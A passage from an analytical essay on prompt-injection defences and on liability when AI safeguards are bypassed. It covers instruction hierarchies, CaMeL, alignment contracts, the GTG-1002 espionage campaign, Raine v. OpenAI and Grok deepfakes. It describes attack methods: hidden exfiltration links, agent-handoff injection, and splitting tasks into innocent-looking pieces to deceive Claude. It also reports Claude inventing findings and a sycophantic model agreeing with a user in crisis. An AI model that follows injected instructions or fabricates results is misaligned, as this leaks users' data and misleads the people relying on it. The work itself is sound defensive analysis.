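The alignment description also covers a case with no attacker. Suppose a customer writes, "Please send a copy of the March invoice to our accountant," and the employee tells her assistant to deal with the email. The assistant should do what the customer asks, because the employee wants it to. A rule against ever acting on requests in emails would prevent EchoLeak, but it would stop the assistant from doing this task.

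### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by their source. The model provider's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in tool results, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI later added the app's developer between the provider and the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

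Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the provider says never to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request. EchoLeak is harder because the employee's and the outsider's instructions don't conflict. Copilot could answer the employee's question and also add the outsider's image link. Under a literal reading of the formula, the model should follow both unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids sending data out or obeying text from tools.

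Guo and colleagues trained the model GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message that conflicted with the task, tried it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, GPT-5-Mini resisted the attack in 63.8 percent of responses before training and 88.2 percent after. The main drawback was slightly worse ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent.

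OpenAI now trains its commercial models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. In a *direct* attack, the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. In an *indirect* attack, such as EchoLeak, the attacker's instructions are in material the model reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77 percent of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests.

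### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test uses 1,804 indirect attacks that people wrote for public competitions. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
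| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2 percent of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others failed 24 to 53 percent of the time.

An attacker can keep trying, though. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

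1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of working, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63 percent chance of at least one success. That isn't much of an obstacle when each attempt is an email, because the attacker can send the same one to a thousand employees.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an older model failed 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been about 38 percent and 99 percent. The model seems to resist every attempt in some situations and fail easily in others, so an attacker who knows its weak spots can succeed much more often than average. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts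 in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th.

The rate also depends on which attacks the testers have collected. The Decoder reported a 2.0 percent success rate within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September figure for the same model, after it added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, is 4.8 percent. The new attacks probably explain most of the increase. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample, up to about 2.3 percent of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable (at 95 percent confidence).

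Training is still worth doing because it makes attacks harder, and every failed attempt leaves an email that a security team might notice. But a worst-case analysis depends on whether any available attack works. Microsoft advises developers to design their systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

### CaMeL, a design that expects the model to be fooled

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a design, CaMeL, in 2025. It limits what untrusted text can cause, even if that text fools a model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an assistant that looks up Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting:

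1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs this program and fetches the chat messages.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the messages and returns Bob's address. It can't use any tools, so it can't send anything itself.
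4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the address gets a label based on this one.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and either allows the action or blocks it.

If a stranger writes "forward all files to me" in the channel, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards files. The stranger could still post a false address for Bob, which the quarantined model might return. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted text would block a message to the false address, but it would also block one to a genuine address, since the label shows only where the address came from.

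CaMeL would not automatically have stopped EchoLeak. Its program would find the relevant emails, summarize them and show the summary to the employee. The outsider's email couldn't add a step to the program, but it could put an image link in the summary. To stop the leak, the designers would have had to realize that loading an image can send data out, and write a policy for it.

### What CaMeL costs

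AgentDojo is a standard test for such systems, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of its attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed only 37.5 percent of the banking tasks with security policies switched on, about half as many as with them off. Some attacks succeeded with the policies off, so a bank's customers would presumably want them on. The result comes from only 16 tasks, though, and the paper is promoting a rival system.

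*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and left the policies off. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent used it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the reduction may shrink as models improve.

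All the attacks that still worked exploited the handoff between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent retrieves the details from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email them to an outside address. A coordinating agent includes the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats all of this text as its user's request, so it writes a program that sends the data to both Julie and the attacker. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the third agent received untrusted data from the first as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions, after which no attack in their test succeeded.

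CaMeL also can't guarantee that the quarantined model's answer is true. A supplier's email might cause the model to report falsely that a rival's bid arrived late, and the employee might then reject the rival, even though no tool had done anything forbidden. A better-trained model could help, and so could an employee who checks the original emails.

### Writing the user's intent as rules

CaMeL's policies cover one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any of it runs. For example, a company might require approval before an AI agent disconnects a computer from its network:

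Always (disconnected(computer) ⇒ approved(computer))

If any path through the program disconnects a computer without approval, CaMeLoT reports that path and prompts the privileged model to fix the program. It can also require that the program eventually take some action, such as closing every support ticket the agent opens.

CaMeLoT can turn a user's request into formulas like these. A language model proposes them, and ordinary software checks that they are well formed and refer to real tools. The software can't check whether a formula matches what the user meant.

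David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, instead have the person in charge write the rules. Their main example is an AI agent that tests a client's website for security flaws. The contract says that the agent may contact only the client's sites, may only read from them, may make at most 10,000 requests, and may report only to an approved dashboard. A monitor outside the model checks every action before it happens. It allows an action only if all five of these conditions hold:

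- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this type of action.
- The contract does not forbid it.
- The action stays within the budget, counting everything the agent has already done.
- Any data the action is recorded as disclosing goes to an approved destination.

If a web page tells the agent to send its findings to a stranger's server, the monitor blocks the request because the server is out of scope. David and colleagues prove that this works for any contract C and any finite sequence P of actions the agent attempts. Write Run_C(P) for the actions the monitor lets through. Then

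Run_C(P) ⊨ C,

which means that those actions satisfy the contract. The proof is computer-checked and assumes nothing about the model, which could be actively trying to break the rules.

The theorem follows fairly directly from the monitor's design, since the monitor lets through only actions that satisfy the contract. Meeting the proof's assumptions in a real system is harder. The monitor has to detect every relevant action and represent it correctly, and the contract has to match what its author meant.

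Suppose Microsoft had written a contract that let Copilot's app contact Microsoft's own servers. EchoLeak's request to Teams would have been in scope, and the monitor would have allowed it unless the monitor had recorded that the web address contained confidential text. The data would have leaked even though the theorem still held, because David and colleagues explicitly exclude information hidden inside allowed messages from their guarantee.

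Contracts suit security testing because the client and the tester already agree in writing on what the tester may do. An employee who asks an assistant to deal with her inbox hasn't written down what it may do, and may not know what she wants until she sees a particular email.

David and colleagues say their framework "does not solve agent alignment" and call what it does "effect-constrained execution". An agent that does nothing satisfies every contract, and an agent that sends the client a false report through the approved dashboard could also satisfy them all.

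## Responsibility when safeguards are circumvented: a spying campaign and a death

The employee in the EchoLeak attack did nothing wrong, because the malicious instructions came from an outsider. But in a jailbreak, the user gets the model past its safeguards. If someone then comes to harm, the developer can blame the user, and the victim can answer that the developer should have built a better safeguard.

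Two cases from 2025 show how different jailbreaks can be. In one, spies lied to Anthropic's Claude about what they were doing and used it to break into organizations' computers. In the other, a 16-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI argued in court that he had misused the product and circumvented its safeguards.

### The spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

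Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the spies had to deceive it. They claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also gave it the work in small pieces that each looked legitimate, so Claude never saw the campaign as a whole.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as which data to take. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, provided Claude's work was as good as theirs. Often it wasn't. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check its results.

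The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks.

Anthropic's account is hard to check because it names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders use to recognize an attacker. Security researchers criticized these omissions at the time. The security researcher Dan Tentler, in a November 2025 Ars Technica article, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it recommends AI for cyber defense in the same document. But the account includes details unflattering to Claude, and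 the small number of successful break-ins makes the campaign look less impressive than the 80 to 90 percent figure suggests.

Other groups have misused Claude since then. Malpedia, a research catalog, lists 37 group codes like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later began to confide in it. He died in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

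The Raines allege that OpenAI designed an unsafe product with inadequate safeguards, failed to warn people about it, and was negligent. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The law firm Tyson & Mendes considers this perhaps the most startling part of the complaint, because it suggests that OpenAI could have detected the crisis and stepped in. But the automated flags may only have been scores in a database, and they don't prove that any employee saw the messages.

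OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. Its lawyers, as quoted by Futurism, wrote that, to the extent anything caused the death, Adam had contributed to it through his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* that they relied on the terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and everyone from bypassing its protective measures. They also invoked Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

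OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Adam to seek help, and that he had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he began using it. It submitted the full transcripts to support its account, but they are under seal, so outsiders can't compare them with the excerpts in the family's complaint.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* includes a more specific claim from the family's side, that OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI had required ChatGPT to have at least some of its conversations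 with Adam, and in those he had no safeguard to circumvent.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can fail without anyone trying to defeat them. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Long conversations are an ordinary way to use a chatbot, especially for a lonely teenager. OpenAI's statement came four months after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove that the company knew about the weakness while he was alive.

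In February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), joined the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families and OpenAI are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects what the families have to prove.

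### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Oregon sued on 17 November, demanding stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

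The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

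The fact that users can get around OpenAI's safeguards can help the company in one lawsuit and hurt it in another. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Adam got around the safeguards and so was partly responsible for the harm. The states cite how easy some of the safeguards are to get around as evidence that OpenAI shouldn't have called the product safe. A state making that claim doesn't have to show who caused a particular death, though it still has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

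### An argument for sharing the blame

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023) give a reason to blame developers less for jailbreaks. They use "model alignment" to mean techniques that change the model's behavior, mainly training it on people's judgments of its answers. Their definition is broader than Christiano's.

They think this training works well for ordinary users. Before it, language models often produced offensive text even when users hadn't asked for it. In 2022, Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days of its release because it tended to produce biased nonsense, while ChatGPT, released a couple of weeks later, was reliable enough to sell to the public.

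Training a model to refuse does little against someone with money or skill. A government can train its own model. A scammer can pay someone to remove the safeguards from an open model, and may be able to do the same to a closed one through further training. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that developers were never going to stop such people this way. Refusal training can still discourage a casual offender, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate, because most people use a finished product and won't install and modify a model themselves.

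They argue that because jailbreaks are deliberate, developers can "legitimately disclaim some measure of responsibility" for what follows. In their fairly mild example, a user tricks a chatbot into insulting the user or producing biased text, and they think it is silly to hold the developer responsible.

In a follow-up, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that even a model with perfect safeguards would lack the context to tell good uses from bad ones. A scam email may look just like an ordinary message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing scam emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses to be outside the model, in email scanners and in monitoring by whoever hosts the model (a later section discusses the privacy drawbacks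 of monitoring).

This second essay is less favorable to developers. Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and say developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs to society, since they profit when people use AI well.

### What the spying campaign changes

The campaign supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. Claude received tasks that a real security tester might request, and the evidence of an attack was in the pattern across many requests. Anthropic caught the group by looking at the activity as a whole, which is the kind of defense they recommend.

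An alignment researcher would also find it hard to call Claude misaligned here. Claude apparently believed it was helping with defensive tests, which Anthropic wants it to do, so by Christiano's definition it was trying to do the right thing but was mistaken about its users. The results it invented are better evidence of misalignment because no principal wanted them, though they also made Claude less useful to the spies.

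Narayanan and colleagues expected that a government would have no need for a commercial chatbot, but this state-sponsored group used one. Claude may have been better than what the group could build, or only cheaper and more convenient. Either way, Anthropic had reason to withhold it from the group.

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of *marginal risk* helps to estimate how much this matters. The marginal risk of a model is the harm that people can do with it, minus the harm they could do without it:

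Marginal risk = H(with the model) − H(with the next best tools)

Suppose a group can break into two companies a year with free tools and six with a leading model. The leading model's marginal risk is four break-ins a year. If the group could get an equally good model without safeguards, the marginal risk would be zero, and the developer's refusal would protect nobody from this group. So it is wrong to assume either that a determined attacker always has an equally good alternative or that every attack with Claude depended on Claude.

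A single failure can also do more damage than it once could. Narayanan and colleagues compared a chatbot's safeguards to content moderation on social media, where one failure usually does little damage. They accepted that software security was a better comparison for models connected to personal data, and expected the moderation comparison to fit less well as AI became more autonomous. In 2025, Claude Code could find and exploit a weakness in a company's network, and models have become far more capable since. Their argument about insulting text doesn't excuse a developer whose model breaks into a company, and they never said that it did.

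### Attacks a designer should expect

Security engineers hold a designer responsible for attacks the designer could have predicted. The attacker's guilt doesn't remove that responsibility. If a bank opens its vault for anyone who claims to be the locksmith, the robber is guilty, but customers will still blame the bank.

Claude's safeguards relied in part on the trust assumption that users told the truth about who they were and why they wanted help. Someone planning a break-in will obviously lie about both. Anthropic also had some warning, because in June 2025 it had identified an earlier case in which someone used Claude in intrusions, though people directed that work more closely.

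A service could replace some of this trust with a check. For example, before Claude scanned a company's website, Anthropic could give the tester a code to post on the site. Posting it would show that the tester controlled the site or had the owner's help. This would have inconvenienced the spies, but also honest testers. It wouldn't help with tasks that don't access the target's systems, such as looking for flaws in a copy of its software.

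Security engineers don't expect a design to withstand every attacker, but a designer should still be judged by how hard the successful attack was. The lie that GTG-1002 told Claude didn't require a state's resources, so even if Anthropic said that a state-sponsored group was out of scope, that wouldn't show that its defense was good enough.

A developer deserves more sympathy the harder its safeguards were to circumvent. If the group had spent a year finding a way past several independent checks, Anthropic would have a much better case for putting most of the blame on the group.

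### Product or service

American courts are applying older liability law, much of it developed for physical goods, to chatbots. Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, so an injured person doesn't have to prove what the company's engineers did wrong. But courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) finds it unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

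The families have a helpful precedent in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her son's death. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the federal court treated the app as a product where her claims came from defects in its design, but not where they came from ideas or expressions within it. The lawyers in the California cases therefore concentrate on ChatGPT's features, objecting to its persistent memory of personal details, its humanlike mannerisms, its tendency to agree with users, and the way it keeps conversations going. A claim that a particular sentence was harmful would be weaker.

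A company can also be liable for a service. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a March 2026 suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, after someone used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit. Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a service provider with professional duties. Establishing that ChatGPT is a service would therefore give OpenAI some protection, but not immunity.

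### Defective design and foreseeable misuse

A plaintiff can argue that a design is defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Courts also look at what the company could have done instead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* lists warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs among the relevant factors.

The Raines could propose that ChatGPT should have stopped the conversation after a certain number of flagged messages, or connected Adam with a person. Each alternative has drawbacks. Stopping the conversation could cut off someone who is helped by talking, and strict rules would block novelists, nurses and grieving relatives. Jurors would have to decide whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT substantially safer without losing too much of its value.

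*Foreseeable misuse* is a use that the maker didn't intend but should have expected. People stand on chairs, so a chair maker has to allow for it, even if a label under the seat forbids it. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and so it counts as the only cause of the harm. "Unforeseeable" therefore matters much more than "unauthorized" in OpenAI's list.

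OpenAI's terms of use don't settle what it could foresee. The lawyers in the coordinated cases cite a Pew survey in which the number of American teenagers who said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled in a year. A company that knows this should expect some of them to use it without asking their parents, and some to be in distress. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines, so it did expect some users to be in distress. It can still argue that it couldn't foresee the particular way Adam got around the safeguards, and the sealed transcripts may support this.

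Foreseeable misuse may also reduce what the company pays. If a jury puts the harm from a defective ladder at $1 million and finds the user 30 percent at fault, the manufacturer owes $700,000.

### Intervening cause

A company can also argue that someone else's later action broke the connection between its conduct and the harm. Lawyers call this an *intervening cause*, or a superseding cause if it relieves the company of liability. Anthropic could point to the spies' crimes. In older cases, courts often held that a suicide broke the connection too, with exceptions.

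The defense usually fails when the later action is the danger that made the company's conduct careless. If a hotel leaves its guests' keys on an unattended desk, it can't avoid liability by blaming the thief who took one, because theft is the reason hotels lock up keys. Anthropic has cyber safeguards because it expects attackers, and OpenAI has self-harm safeguards because it expects users at risk. So if either company's safeguard was unreasonably weak, it can't defend itself just by pointing to what the attacker or user did.

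Adam's history of depression gives OpenAI an argument that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. If he told ChatGPT about that history, it also gives his parents an argument that the danger was visible in the conversation. A jury might accept both arguments, because the first concerns what caused his death and the second concerns what OpenAI could foresee.

### Reasonable care

If courts decide that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for *negligence*, which means a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

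B < P · L

This assumes the precaution would prevent the harm entirely. Safeguards on a model only make harm less likely, so P should be the amount by which they reduce the probability of harm.

Suppose a developer can check the identity of security testers for $2 million a year. Without the check, there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone will use the model for a break-in that costs the victim $50 million. If the check cuts this chance to 4 percent, it prevents 0.06 × $50 million = $3 million of expected harm a year, so the developer should pay for it. If most attackers could fake identity documents and the chance fell only to 8 percent, the check would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year and wouldn't be worth its cost.

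The result depends on what attackers can do, which a threat model describes. A developer that has never written one will struggle to show that it took reasonable care, because it won't have estimated how much any safeguard would help. The formula is much less useful for a case like Adam's, since people disagree about how to put a price on a life. Jurors will probably ask instead whether a careful company that knew what OpenAI knew would have done more.

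### Suing the people who get past safeguards

A company can also take legal action against people who bypass its safeguards. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group used exposed customer logins to reach AI services, changed what the services would do, and sold access along with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft later named four of the developers, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Some image tools have no safeguard against such requests.

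Microsoft had a fairly strong case because the group had used other people's logins. Someone who jailbreaks a model from their own account may only have broken the terms of use. If companies sued over that alone, they could frighten off researchers who find and report weaknesses. A lawsuit is also unlikely to deter a group backed by a foreign state.

Members of the US Congress are considering a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The organizations that GTG-1002 attacked were third parties, but whether the rule would cover them depends on whose intentions count, because the spies intended the break-ins and Anthropic didn't. The rule does not seem to cover Adam's death, because he was a user and not a third party.

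### When the user is the person to protect

The word "attacker" describes the users in the spying campaign well. They wanted to harm other people, they lied to get past the safeguard, and banning them protected their targets. A security engineer can list the spies as adversaries and their targets as protected parties.

Adam would be on both lists. If OpenAI is right that he circumvented its safeguards, he was someone the design had to withstand. He was also the person those safeguards existed to protect. Similarly, a fence around a swimming pool has to keep out the toddler whose life it might save. When a toddler gets over the fence, people ask whether it was high enough rather than saying that the toddler misused it.

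The definition of an adversary used so far doesn't require bad intentions, so an engineer could count Adam as one. But engineers usually respond to adversaries by shutting them out, and that could be the wrong response to someone in his position, because a safeguard for him succeeds only if he gets help. Banning the spies was most of what Anthropic needed to do for their targets, but if OpenAI had banned Adam, he would still have been in danger, and possibly more alone.

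A threat model written to protect Adam would probably include OpenAI as an adversary, much as Troncoso and her colleagues included the toll company. His parents allege that OpenAI knew that "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance," as Tyson & Mendes quote the complaint. The state attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of encouraging dependency to increase use. If they are right, OpenAI had a financial reason to make ChatGPT a companion that a vulnerable teenager would find hard to leave. An engineer can plan for this motive without proving it. She could, for instance, require that the staff who decide when ChatGPT should end a conversation not be paid based on how long people use it.

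The alignment approach does not require an attacker, so it describes the conversations more naturally. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o, the model Adam used, "insufficiently aligned" with users. A model that learns to please people will tend to agree with them, even when they are wrong about what is good for them. It is hard to say whether such a model is aligned on Christiano's definition, because a person in crisis can ask for something they would not want a month later. A model with good values would care about how Adam was doing as well as what he had asked for.

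But the model was not the only thing that could have gone wrong. If OpenAI told ChatGPT to keep engaging in these discussions, ChatGPT was following one of its principals, and the mistake was OpenAI's. OpenAI may also have been at fault in how it handled the 377 flagged messages. An alignment researcher would look at how ChatGPT answered them, while a security engineer would want to know who was supposed to respond to the flags. To respond, though, someone at OpenAI would probably have had to read a teenager's private conversations.

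## Image tools that undress real people at a user's request

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of his social network X. In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok a feature for altering images and videos, and X users soon realized they could ask it to undress people in photographs. Grok produced millions of sexualized images of people who had not consented, mainly women and girls, according to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Some images showed minors, and some put women in violent or humiliating scenes.

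### What xAI changed, and who sued

Musk at first laughed at the images, and he praised X's user growth while people were still making them. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualized images of well-known women and of minors on 7 January 2026. xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation that month.

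The restrictions didn't end the problem. In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual *deepfakes* (realistic fake images of real people) on Grok's website, showing celebrities and an American politician. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. The guides suggest that Grok could still make such images. The images on the website don't prove this, because they may predate the restrictions.

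xAI has treated at least one user as the wrongdoer. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. The people in such pictures have sued Musk's companies instead. Three teenagers in Tennessee brought one case, which describes abusers using high school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them. Other plaintiffs say Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children (Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

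In late November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that Musk's companies misled the public about Grok's safety and failed to stop the images from spreading on X. The company responded with a long statement about protecting children. The suits are at an early stage. Clubic reports that SpaceX had already estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

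### Bypassed safeguards, missing safeguards and nudify sites

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a real person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get around the blocks. When they do, how much blame the developer deserves depends partly on how hard the blocks were to bypass, as in the case of the spies who lied to Claude.

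In December, Grok's users seem to have gotten these images just by asking, without any trick. Virginia and Oregon allege that xAI deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. In its complaint, Virginia says the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits." Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) gives a further allegation in its title. A mode for nudity wouldn't by itself show that xAI meant Grok to undress real people, since users could also apply it to invented characters. But a company that combines such a mode with a photo editor should expect some users to try it on people they know.

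*Nudify* sites are built to remove the clothes from anyone in an uploaded photo, and many can also turn the photo into a sexual video. The ten most popular drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Their main precaution seems to be a checkbox or pop-up where the user confirms that the person in the photo has agreed.

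Mantzarlis and a co-author tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test shows how easy the sites are to use, but not what they would do with a photo of a real person who hadn't agreed, because a site that could somehow recognize real people would have had no reason to refuse this picture.

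### Aligned with the user

If a man uploads a colleague's portrait from the company website and asks for a nude version, a tool that makes one is intent-aligned with him by Christiano's definition, because it tried to do what he wanted. (It is a stretch to say that an image model tries to do anything, but a chatbot that passed his request along would also be intent-aligned with him.) The definition covers the colleague, a third party, only if the man cares what she wants, and his request is good evidence that he doesn't.

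Making the tool more intent-aligned would not help the woman in the picture. A tool that tried harder to do what the user wanted would ask what he had in mind and keep revising the picture until he was satisfied.

An alignment researcher can fairly reply that Christiano wanted to isolate one technical problem, how to get an AI to try to do what anyone wants, and never meant to define a good system. In the AXRP interview, his stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. If developers can't get a model to pursue the goals they choose, they can't reliably get it to protect the colleague either.

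The researcher can add that developers do train models to refuse to harm other people. According to a comment in the forum discussion *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, the major AI companies seem to call a model "aligned" if it does what users want, respects moral norms and doesn't produce harmful content. By that standard, a model that undresses the colleague is badly aligned.

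I think the reply is right about what the definition is for. Anyone who gives that reply also concedes most of what a privacy engineer would say about this case. If "aligned" means only that the tool serves its user, then calling a tool aligned gives the colleague no reason to feel safe. Someone has to decide that her interests limit what the user can get, and that decision can't come from the narrow definition.

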